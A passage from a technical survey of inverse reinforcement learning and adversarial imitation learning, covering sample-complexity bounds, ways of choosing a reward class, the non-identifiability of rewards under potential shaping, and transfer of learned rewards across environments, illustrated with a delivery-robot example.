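In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, GenPQR kept the mean squared error of the reward below 0.5 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 40. The error of DeepPQR, an older method that uses only transitions in which the expert took the reference action, rose above 4. The simulated expert followed the assumed model, so these results measure only estimation error.

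### Rewards as tests for a policy

So far, a reward class has been a list of possible explanations for the expert's behaviour. In adversarial imitation learning it is a list of tests. The learner looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in the class, and an opponent looks for the reward that separates the two most clearly. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching is the linear case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measure the remaining difference by

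$$d_{\mathcal R}(\pi_E,\pi)=\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\big\{\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]\big\},$$

where the expectations are long-run average rewards per step.

A small reward class makes the test easy to pass. Suppose a learner takes the park on 18% of mornings and 82% of afternoons, the reverse of what the operator does. Its trips average 7.5 minutes, the same as the operator's, so the distance is zero for the minutes-only class. But the learner passes close to pedestrians 4.45 times per trip instead of 2.55, and scores 0.95 points lower on the operator's true reward. If the class also includes rewards that depend on close passes, the distance is no longer zero.

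A larger class takes more data. Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$d_{\mathcal R}(\pi_E,\hat\pi)-\inf_\pi d_{\mathcal R}(\pi_E,\pi)\le O\Bigg(B\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N+\ln(1/\delta)}{nT/\zeta}}\Bigg)+\epsilon.$$

Here $B$ is the largest reward, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $T$ is their length. $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class at accuracy $\sqrt{\zeta/(nT)}$, and $\epsilon$ is the error from not solving the minimisation exactly. The factor $\zeta$ plays the same role as the mixing time. The proof cuts each trajectory into blocks and treats alternate blocks as nearly independent, which works if the dependence of the expert's behaviour on its past decays exponentially.

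For kernel rewards, Chen and colleagues use a finite approximation with $q$ features, and their bound grows as $\sqrt q$ because of the covering argument. If the weights and feature vectors have bounded norms, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most the product of the two norm bounds divided by the square root of the sample size, whatever the value of $q$. A bound based on Rademacher complexity would also apply to kernels with infinitely many features.

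In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) obtain a similar estimation error from Rademacher complexities. They point out that a simple class of tests generalises better, but that a rich one is needed to close the gap in true return. SRM cannot settle this trade-off, although it looks like the usual one between estimation and approximation. For any policy, adding rewards to the class can only increase the distance, and it also increases the penalty. SRM would therefore always select the smallest class, even if it contained only the zero reward, under which all policies are equally good. Demonstrations can show that a class of explanations is too small, because even its best reward predicts them badly, but they cannot show which rewards are missing from a class of tests, so the designer has to decide which rewards the learner should do well on.

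The worst-case loss that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse is also a game between a reward and a policy. The same optimisation can therefore use the reward class as a set of possible explanations, if the analyst keeps the reward, or as a set of tests, if the analyst keeps the policy.

### A fast rate for a regularised game

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study a learner that has $n$ expert trajectories and can interact with the environment for $K$ episodes. According to their survey of earlier results, methods for general reward classes needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ trajectories and $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes to reach an error of $\epsilon$. They reduce both to $1/\epsilon$ by regularising the game between the learner and an opponent that chooses the reward. The regularisation penalises the learner for moving away from a reference policy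 and the opponent for choosing large rewards. The penalty on rewards is quadratic and averaged over the behaviour of the expert and the learner. The distance from equilibrium in this regularised game is of order $1/K+1/n$, up to logarithms.

The penalties help by adding curvature, much as in the linear theorem. In the proof, the sampling error for a pair of rewards depends on their mean squared difference, and the quadratic penalty adds a term of the same form with the opposite sign that cancels it. The cancellation holds even though the algorithm reuses the same demonstrations in every episode.

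The number of expert trajectories needed grows with the logarithm of the reward class's covering number. The number of episodes needed also grows with the class's eluder dimension, which measures how often a new state-action pair can still reveal a disagreement between functions that agreed on all earlier pairs. Zhou and colleagues also assume Bellman completeness, which means that for every reward in the class and every future value the algorithm might compute, the class of $Q$ functions contains the resulting target exactly. A richer reward class therefore needs a richer class of $Q$ functions.

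The fast rate applies only to the regularised game. Suppose the reward class is convex and contains zero, $\kappa$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty, and $T$ is the horizon. If the learner has an error of $\epsilon$ in the regularised game, its return can be lower than the expert's by up to

$$\sqrt{2\kappa T(\epsilon+b)},$$

as long as this is at most $\kappa T$. The bias $b$ comes from the pull towards the reference policy, and more data does not remove it. Even with $b=0$ and $\kappa=T=1$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.14. A hundred times more data lowers this only to 0.014, so the return improves at the old rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Zhou and colleagues say themselves that their result does not carry over directly to the ordinary imitation gap, and they cite lower bounds of order $1/\epsilon^2$ for stochastic experts.

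### Networks of practical size

Belomestny and colleagues give explicit formulas for the network sizes in their proof. The table uses these formulas with smoothness 2, $G=1$ and an accuracy of 0.1 for $Q$.

| State variables | Hidden layers | Units per layer | Weights per action, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 4,320 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 131 | 1.2 million | 160 trillion |

The estimation error is roughly the number of weights divided by $N/t_{\mathrm{mix}}$, so the guarantee would need billions of steps even with two state variables. Much smaller networks can surely represent most functions of two variables to this accuracy. The formulas cover even the hardest function in the class, so they are useful for finding the rate but not for choosing an architecture.

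The theorem also assumes that the analyst finds the best network of a given size, but in practice people stop gradient descent without knowing whether they have found it. Chen and colleagues analyse alternating gradient steps, but only for kernel rewards, and they prove convergence only to a stationary point, where the optimisation error $\epsilon$ in their generalisation bound could still be large.

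Bounds based on the size of the weights are less sensitive to the number of units. Chen and colleagues analyse ReLU networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The reward then changes no more than the features do, which rules out steep penalties for events such as collisions. Allowing a norm of 2 in each of ten layers would permit slopes up to 1,024 times as steep, but it could also multiply the sampling error by as much unless the designer caps the rewards.

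For networks of ordinary size, held-out data are more informative than any of these bounds. With one long log, the analyst can test the fitted policies on later steps, leaving a gap of a few mixing times after the training data. The margin of error then also depends on $p_{\min}$ and the mixing time. The test measures how well each policy predicts the expert's actions, but it cannot distinguish between compatible rewards.

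## Theory: other principles for restricting or choosing rewards

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) penalises large reward classes. Other methods shorten the planning horizon, test predictions on held-out behaviour, put a prior on rewards, or report every reward that fits. The differences are easiest to see when two classes predict the expert's behaviour equally well.

Suppose the delivery robot's analyst is considering two such classes. The pedestrian class has the usual weights for minutes and close passes. The sun class replaces close passes with a feature that equals 1 for an afternoon trip through the park and 0 otherwise, because low sun may dazzle the robot's camera there. Deducting three points for such a trip has the same effect as deducting half a point for each of the six extra close passes. Both classes therefore predict that the robot goes through the park on 82% of mornings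 and 18% of afternoons, so the analyst cannot tell them apart from any log of these deliveries.

The difference matters once the environment changes. If the city puts a fence along the path, an afternoon trip through the park has only two close passes, the same number as the street. The park is now 1.5 points better in the afternoon under the pedestrian reward, while the street is still 1.5 points better under the sun reward.

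### Shortening the planning horizon

In a task with many steps, the analyst has to choose a discount factor as well as a reward. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the discount factor should often be lower than the expert's own, because planning less far ahead can produce fewer different policies and so leaves less room to overfit.

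Their theorem assumes a deterministic expert with discount factor $\gamma_0$ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The analyst has $N$ state-action pairs and uses a discount factor $\gamma\le\gamma_0$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the set of states and $\Pi_\gamma$ the set of policies that are optimal for some permitted reward at $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy loses at most

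$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

of the expert's true return from any starting state. (The published statement has $2\delta$ in the logarithm, but the derivation gives $\delta$.) The first term is the estimation error, which grows with $\gamma$ because errors in the reward add up over more steps. The second is the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it vanishes at $\gamma=\gamma_0$.

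A second theorem states that the set $\Pi_\gamma$ never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises, contains a single policy at $\gamma=0$, and can become very large as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The preprint *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves the last claim for one specially constructed transition rule. The claim about $\gamma=0$ holds only if all permitted rewards agree on the best immediate action in each state. Otherwise, any deterministic policy is optimal at every discount factor under a reward of 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for all others.

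Even when the rewards do agree, $\Pi_\gamma$ grows only at zero and has the same size for every positive $\gamma$. Suppose that delivering a parcel at once earns 1 point, while charging the battery first earns nothing now and $x$ points at the next step. Charging first is optimal at $\gamma=0.9$ if $x$ is above 1.1, and at $\gamma=0.1$ if $x$ is above 10. A lower discount factor doesn't rule out charging, but only requires a larger later reward. The same holds in general. If a policy is optimal for $r$ at discount factor $\gamma'$, with optimal values $V(s)$, it is also optimal at $\gamma$ for

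$$r(s,a)+\Big(\frac{\gamma'}{\gamma}-1\Big)V(s).$$

The added term is the same for every action in a state, so the best immediate action does not change. A shorter horizon restricts the policies only if something also limits later rewards relative to differences in immediate reward. For example, if $x$ cannot exceed 5, any discount factor below 0.2 rules out charging first.

Only the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ still favours a shorter horizon. The table shows the best discount factor according to the bound for 100 states, four actions, $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma_0=0.99$ and 95% confidence, counting all $4^{100}$ deterministic policies. The highest possible return is 100.

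| State-action pairs | Discount factor with the lowest bound | Loss the bound permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 98.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 85 |
| 12,000,000 | 0.99 | 49 |

With a class of constant size, the bound favours a shorter horizon only when the bound permits a loss of more than half the highest return. By comparison, 760 pairs from uniformly drawn states are enough to see the expert act in all 100 states with 95% probability, and the analyst could then copy the policy exactly.

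The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that some reward compatible with the estimated policy is close to the true one, but then applies this result to whichever reward the algorithm returns. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a shorter horizon is better, although it often was in the simulations by Xu and colleagues.

### Predicting held-out behaviour

Cross-validation repeats the held-out test from the background section several times. The analyst divides the demonstrations into, say, five parts, fits each class on four of them and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been the test data once. With the log-likelihood as the score, the average estimates the expected loss of a reward fitted from four-fifths of the data. This estimate includes both the approximation error and the estimation error, so the analyst does not need a measure of class size. A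 confidence margin is harder to derive than for a single test set, because the five fits share data. The winning class's score is also too optimistic, because the analyst chose the class for having the best score.

Xu and colleagues use a simpler version to choose the discount factor. For each of 20 candidate values, they fit a reward on 80% of the state-action pairs and count the states in the remaining 20% where the learned policy acts differently from the expert.

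This kind of random split can make the test too easy. With 200 pairs drawn uniformly from 100 states, about 80% of the validation pairs come from states that also appear in the training data. A deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, so a method that only memorises actions would pass. Holding out all the pairs from certain states is a better test of generalisation.

Held-out data cannot distinguish between compatible rewards, so the pedestrian and sun classes get the same score on every test set drawn from the log. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different optimal policies elsewhere.

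Demonstrations from a second environment can quickly distinguish the two rewards. After the city builds the fence, the pedestrian reward predicts the park on 82% of afternoons and the sun reward on 18%. Five afternoon deliveries would move the log-odds by 4.8 on average, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 to 1.

### Bayesian selection

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before seeing any demonstrations. The marginal likelihood of a class is the probability of the observed actions averaged over this prior:

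$$P(D\mid\mathcal R)=\int P(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal R)\,dw,$$

where $D$ is the data and $w$ the vector of weights. A class with an extra feature can fit the data at least as well, but it spreads its prior over more weights, most of which fit badly. The average falls if the extra feature doesn't improve the fit enough to compensate. In large samples, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is roughly the best log-likelihood in the class minus $(d/2)\ln n$ for $d$ weights and $n$ demonstrations. Unlike Akaike's penalty, this one grows with the sample, so the probability of choosing an irrelevant feature falls towards zero.

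Suppose the operator takes the park on four of five mornings and one of five afternoons, and each weight has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The marginal likelihood of the two-feature class is then about 9 times that of the minutes-only class. In the earlier illustration, SRM needed more than 60 deliveries to switch. The Bayesian calculation needs fewer because it uses the exact likelihood and the prior instead of a bound that must hold for every distribution.

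This advantage depends heavily on the prior. If the weight on close passes instead has a uniform prior between 0 and 10, the ratio falls from 9:1 to 1:1, even though the best fit is the same. A wide prior penalises the class for all the large weights it includes, so it is less cautious than it may look.

The same idea works for rewards that are not linear. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, use a prior under which the rewards $u$ at any set of $m$ states have a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines the covariance matrix $K$, with a parameter for each feature that controls how much the feature matters. The logarithm of the prior density is

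$$-\tfrac12u^\top K^{-1}u-\tfrac12\ln\det K-\tfrac m2\ln2\pi.$$

The first term penalises reward patterns that are unlikely under the kernel. The second penalises kernels that spread their probability over many patterns. Levine and colleagues choose the reward values and kernel parameters by maximising their joint posterior probability. They do not average over the reward values, so the method is only partly Bayesian selection.

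The method in Choi and Kim (2013), *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds its own features by combining simple yes-or-no features with "and". Its prior does not fix the number of combinations in advance. The method could build the feature of the sun class from "afternoon" and "park", but it could not build a count of close passes unless the designer supplied suitable starting features, so the choice of features still matters.

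### A performance bound from the posterior

Someone who wants to deploy a learned policy needs to know how much return it might lose. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) estimates this loss for any policy, whether or not it was learned from the demonstrations. It builds on *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(cQ^*(s,a))$. $Q^*$ is the optimal value without an entropy bonus, and $c$ measures how reliably the expert chooses good actions.

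The algorithm samples rewards from the posterior, the distribution over rewards given the demonstrations. For each sampled reward, it computes the difference between the best possible return and the return of the policy under evaluation. It then sorts these losses. To bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence from 1,000 samples, it takes the 961st smallest loss, 11 places above the 950th to allow for sampling error. The absolute values of the reward weights must sum to one, because otherwise scaling up the reward could make the loss arbitrarily large.

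A policy that always goes through the park loses 1.5 points every afternoon, so its true loss is 0.75 points per trip. Suppose the log has 50 mornings and 50 afternoons, with trips through the park on 41 of the mornings and 9 of the afternoons. With a uniform prior and the correct $c=1$, the bound is about 1.1.

Brown and Niekum compare their method with a worst-case bound, the largest difference in any feature expectation between the policy and the demonstrations. For this policy the bound is about 2.5, because it covers the case of an operator who cares only about close passes, which the log makes very unlikely. Even this bound holds only if the demonstrator is optimal. If the operator did care only about close passes, the policy would lose three points per trip, which is more than the bound.

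The 95% confidence covers only the error from drawing a finite number of rewards. The formula treats the draws as independent, but the sampler moves in small steps, so successive draws resemble each other. The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the assumed model. For example, setting $c=2$ instead of 1 lowers the bound for the same log to about 0.65, which is below the true loss.

More data usually reduces the influence of the prior, but not its influence on the relative probabilities of compatible rewards. Suppose the robot keeps to the street in the afternoon after the city builds the fence. It loses 1.5 points per trip if the pedestrian reward is right and nothing if the sun reward is right. The 95th percentile of the loss is zero if the analyst gives the pedestrian reward a prior probability of 4%, and 1.5 if the analyst gives it 6%. Observing more deliveries from before the fence was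 built would not change these probabilities. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Suppose a robot can go home or continue to a square, where it can take either of two streets. If each of the four actions has an independent reward, uniform between −1 and 1, continuing is optimal 64% of the time, because the robot can then choose the better of the two streets. They construct priors under which the expert is equally likely to demonstrate any policy.

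### Reporting every compatible reward

An analyst can also postpone the choice and report every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour, known as the feasible set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for an optimal expert, a finite horizon $T$ and rewards between −1 and 1. A reward within these limits belongs to the set exactly when one can write it as

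$$r_t(s,a)=V_t(s)-\mathbb E[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a]-A_t(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\},$$

with any functions $V_t$ and $A_t\ge0$, where $V_{T+1}=0$. The first two terms make all actions in a state equally good over the whole task. The last subtracts an arbitrary penalty from actions that the expert never takes. How often the expert takes an action makes no difference as long as it is more than never. For the robot's operator, who sometimes takes the worse route, this set would contain only rewards that value both routes equally. A soft-optimal expert therefore needs a different definition.

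The analyst has to estimate the transition rule in order to calculate the set. Metelli and colleagues call an estimated set accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in either set is within $\varepsilon$ of some reward in the other, for all states, actions and steps. Even if the expert's policy is known, any algorithm that achieves this with probability $1-\delta$ needs, in the worst case, on the order of

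$$\frac{T^3|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac1\delta+|\mathcal S|\Big)$$

queries to a simulator of the environment, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions. Sampling every action equally often in every state and at every step achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition rule is the same at every step, $T^2$ replaces $T^3$. These are samples of the environment, so the result does not say how many demonstrations the analyst needs.

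The proof combines two difficult problems. In the first, a single hidden action leads to a good state slightly more often than the others, and the learner has to find that action to know how large a penalty it needs. This gives the term with $\ln(1/\delta)$. In the second, each action slightly changes the probabilities of many next states, in one of exponentially many patterns. The estimate has to be right for every possible $V_t$, so the learner must identify the whole pattern, which gives the extra factor of $|\mathcal S|$.

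Restricting the reward class can make it harder to estimate the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert's preferred action leads to a quiet street 51% of the time and a busy one otherwise, while the alternative leads to the quiet street 50% of the time. If rewards depend only on the state, the quiet street must be worth at least as much as the busy one. Estimating the 51% as 49% would reverse this conclusion, and the estimated set would be far from the true one. If rewards also depend on the action, a small penalty on the alternative can compensate for the error. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that stay the same at every step and for rewards that require a minimum gap between the best action and the rest. They add that state-only rewards are hard to recover by estimating this set, but not unlearnable in general.

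### Choosing the safest option for the intended use

A set of rewards does not tell a robot what to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the option $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set $\mathcal F$:

$$\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(r,x).$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ depends on the intended use. For planning in a new environment, $x$ is a policy and the loss is its regret there. The analyst can also use the minimum to see how large the loss could still be after the best choice.

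With the pedestrian and sun rewards, the robot should go through the park on half of the fenced afternoons. Its expected regret is then 0.75 under either reward. If it always took the same route, its regret could be 1.5.

Lazzati and Metelli develop an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of estimating how much the expert prefers one policy to another. Given demonstrations and comparisons, it finds the largest and smallest differences in return that any feasible reward allows and reports their midpoint, so the worst-case error is half the distance between them. Finding each difference is a convex problem, which makes it practical to solve. If some reward satisfies every constraint with a margin of $\xi$, then on the order of $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T^5/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$ trajectories from each policy, up to logarithms, are enough to keep the extra error to at most $\epsilon$. For demonstrations,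 the algorithm also has to explore the environment to estimate its transition rule, and the bound for this exploration is larger by a factor of about $|\mathcal S|$.

In their example, an agent values three kinds of object on a road, and the true difference between two policies is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible differences still range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns 0.20 and guarantees an error of at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

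The safest reward need not belong to the feasible set. Suppose one reward gives three actions the values 1, 0 and ½, and another gives them 0, 1 and ½. The third action loses ½ in either case, while the first or second could lose 1. But no weighted average of the two rewards makes the third action the only best one, so the analyst would have to choose a reward outside the set.

The worst case also requires a limit on the size of rewards, since otherwise the loss could be infinite. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that this limit introduces its own bias, and that the worst-case policy is often hard to compute and too cautious. They propose minimising the average regret instead. The return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average regret is the best policy for the average reward. They derive a formula for this average reward, called the centroid,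 over a bounded part of the feasible set. However, the result depends on how the rewards are weighted. With equal weights on the pedestrian and sun rewards, the two routes are equally good on a fenced afternoon, and any small change in the weights makes one route better.

### When two classes fit equally well

The table compares the methods on logs from before the fence. The combined class has weights for minutes, close passes and afternoon park trips, and it predicts the same choices as the two smaller classes.

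| Method | Pedestrian or sun class | Pedestrian or combined class |
|---|---|---|
| SRM with a penalty for the number of rewards | Tie if both have equally many rewards | Pedestrian |
| Shorter horizon | Tie | Tie |
| Held-out likelihood | Tie | Tie |
| Marginal likelihood | Depends on the priors | Depends on the priors |
| Feasible set | Report both rewards | Report the larger set |
| Worst-case loss after the fence | Tie | Pedestrian |

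The horizon makes no difference here because each delivery involves a single decision. The marginal likelihood can break the tie between the pedestrian and sun classes, but for reasons unrelated to the operator. With a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the penalty for a close pass and from 0 to 10 on the penalty for an afternoon park trip, it favours the pedestrian class by a ratio that approaches 5 to 3 as data accumulate. If the second prior ends at 6 instead of 10, the two classes tie, and the pedestrian class is favoured over the combined class by a ratio that approaches 2 to 1.

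The preference for the pedestrian class in the last row is misleading. On a fenced afternoon, the park appears to have no risk if the analyst considers only that class, and the street appears to have none if the analyst considers only the sun class. The combined class has a worst-case loss of 0.75 because it includes both explanations. Adding rewards to a class can never reduce its worst-case loss, so choosing the class with the lowest worst-case loss favours classes that leave out alternative explanations.

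## Limits that more data and stronger penalties cannot remove

The pedestrian and sun rewards came from different classes, but rewards within a single class can also explain the expert's behaviour equally well and lead to different actions elsewhere. For soft-optimal experts, one formula describes all the rewards that fit their behaviour.

### The formula for compatible rewards

Suppose an analyst knows the expert's policy $\pi$, the transition rule, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the entropy weight $\beta$ exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that $\pi$ is soft-optimal for a reward $r$ if and only if

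$$r(s,a)=\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a]$$

for some function $v$ of the state. Any $v$ will do.

To derive the formula, take logarithms in the softmax rule, which gives $\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. By definition, $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a]$. Substituting this and solving for $r$ gives the formula with $v=V$. For the converse, choose any $v$ and define $r$ by the formula. If $v$ were the value function, $Q(s,a)$ would equal $\beta\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$, and therefore

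$$\beta\ln\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)=v(s)+\beta\ln\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s).$$

This equation defines the soft-optimal value function and has only one solution when $\gamma<1$, so $v$ is the value function and the softmax rule gives back $\pi$. Belomestny and colleagues state the same result for continuous states as their Proposition 3.1. Their least-squares step picks one $v$ for convenience, and they say that it does not remove the ambiguity.

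With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one. The other 100 are the values of $v$, which cannot be inferred from the behaviour. Any two rewards compatible with the policy therefore differ by $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]$ for some function $f$. This change, known as potential shaping, moves reward between the present and the future without changing which action is better.

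### Swapping two destinations

Suppose that, from the start, action $a$ leads to place A and action $b$ leads to place B. From either place, the task ends after one more step, and rewards are not discounted. The true reward is 1 for taking $a$ and 0 for everything else. An alternative reward, which gives 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$, 0 at A and −1 at B, comes from shaping the true reward with $f=-1$ at B and $f=0$ elsewhere. Now suppose the destinations are swapped, so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A.

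| Dynamics | Reward | Return of $a$ | Return of $b$ | Margin for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Original | Alternative | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Swapped | True | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Swapped | Alternative | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A driver who always takes the coast road ($a$) may like that road or may dislike the place where the other road ($b$) ends. With $\beta=1$, a soft-optimal expert takes $a$ on 73% of trips in the original environment under either reward. If the two roads' destinations are then swapped, a planner that maximises the destination-based reward takes $b$ every time. When the true reward is for the road itself, this planner loses one point per trip, the most that any policy can lose.

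An alternative reward that produces the same distribution over trajectories as the true reward has zero excess risk, so more demonstrations cannot rule it out. A stronger penalty doesn't help either, because structural risk minimisation (SRM) adds the same penalty to every reward in a class.

A smaller class can remove the ambiguity and still give the wrong answer. A class that contains only rewards for being at B has one weight and exactly one compatible reward, which leads to the wrong action after the swap. As with the pedestrian and sun classes, SRM cannot choose between this class and one that contains only rewards for taking $a$. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which one expert is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state, but those conditions are useful only if the expert's reward has that form.

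Cao and colleagues compare the problem to the Lucas critique in economics. When a government changes its policy, people change how they decide, so a model fitted to their old decisions may fail to predict the new ones. Economists predicting the effect of a new tax therefore need to know what people value as well as how they behaved before.

### Demonstrations under different dynamics

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment can resolve the ambiguity. Each expert's policy gives a version of the formula with its own unknown function, $v_1$ or $v_2$. Since the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must agree for every state and action:

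$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\mathbb E_1[v_1(s')\mid s,a]-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\mathbb E_2[v_2(s')\mid s,a]=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

These are linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the rank of the system is at most $2|\mathcal S|-1$. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank reaches this maximum.

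In the swap example, a second expert acting in the swapped environment takes $a$ on 73% of trips under the true reward and on 27% under the alternative. The reward is still not fully determined, because adding the same amount at A and B, or to both actions at the start, does not affect any choice. Alternatively, the second expert could act in the original environment with a different discount factor. If the expert counts the second step at half its value, the alternative reward favours $a$ by only half a point, and the share of trips on which the expert takes $a$ falls from 73% to 62%. Under the true reward, it stays at 73%.

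No number of experts can identify the whole reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather or market prices do. An extra five points on rainy days would never affect a decision, so the experts' behaviour cannot reveal it. However, a planner does not need to identify the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition, which tests whether every reward compatible with the first two experts yields an optimal policy in a third environment. It holds exactly when a third expert in that environment would add no information about the reward.

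They check both conditions on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With two experts who face different amounts of variation, the system has rank 552, but identification would require rank 799. The transfer condition still holds for a third environment with much larger variation. If the analyst also knows that the reward is a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two experts are enough to identify the weights exactly.

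### When the environments are too similar

A rank condition either holds or fails, and real logs give only estimates of the experts' policies. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-state example in which the condition holds but transfer still fails. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learned reward is its negative.

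In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random under either reward. In the second, one action makes staying in state 0 slightly more likely. If the difference is five percentage points, with a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta=1$, the expert takes that action in state 0 49% of the time under the true reward and 51% under its negative. The analyst would need about 2,800 visits to state 0 to reach odds of 20 to 1. In the third environment, state 0 always leads to state 1, and the agent can then choose whether to stay there. The learned reward favours leaving. Solving this problem gives a loss of about 1.1, more than three times the loss from choosing actions at random. (The paper gives 4.81, which does not match the environment it describes.)

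Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank with an angle. For each environment, the shaping terms $f(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s')\mid s,a]$ form a subspace of changes that the expert's behaviour cannot reveal. Two experts leave only the intersection of their subspaces undetermined. But if the subspaces are nearly parallel, a reward can lie close to the true one as far as either expert can show, and still be far from it. The relevant measure is the second principal angle $\theta_2$ between the subspaces, because the first is always zero (both subspaces contain the constants). If each expert is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

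$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ describe the curvature of the entropy bonus. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees raises the bound by a factor of 66.

The bound is useful mainly for its dependence on the angle. With the usual entropy bonus, it contains the factors $|\mathcal A|^{2+1/(1-\gamma)}$ and $\exp(2R/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R$ is the largest reward. For four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=\beta=1$, their product is about $8\times10^{15}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open the question of when they can be improved.

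With a single expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

$$\frac2\eta\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two rewards in the class and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. The second is small only if the environments are similar or the class is narrow.

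### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

If demonstrations are hard to collect but the environment is easy to change, a learner can choose the dynamics in which the expert acts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for linear rewards and a finite set of dynamics. Their algorithm first cycles through the set to get a rough estimate of the reward weights. It then collects demonstrations in the environment where behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain.

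After $n$ rounds with $m$ trajectories each, Theorem 3.6 bounds the loss in every available environment by a quantity of order

$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm},$$

up to logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward dimensions that the available dynamics can reveal together, and $d_\star$ is an effective dimension like the one in the fast-rate theorem. The number of available environments affects only the length of the first phase. If the learner kept cycling, the same analysis would replace $d_U$ with that number, so 100 environments that reveal ten dimensions would need up to ten times as many demonstrations. The result requires the first phase to take at most half the budget, and it limits the number of trajectories per round. In simulations, the algorithm performed well with a much shorter first phase than the theory requires.

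Theorem 3.7 covers an environment $P$ outside the available set. The bound becomes

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\Big)+O\big(g_\perp(P)\,B_w^2\big),$$

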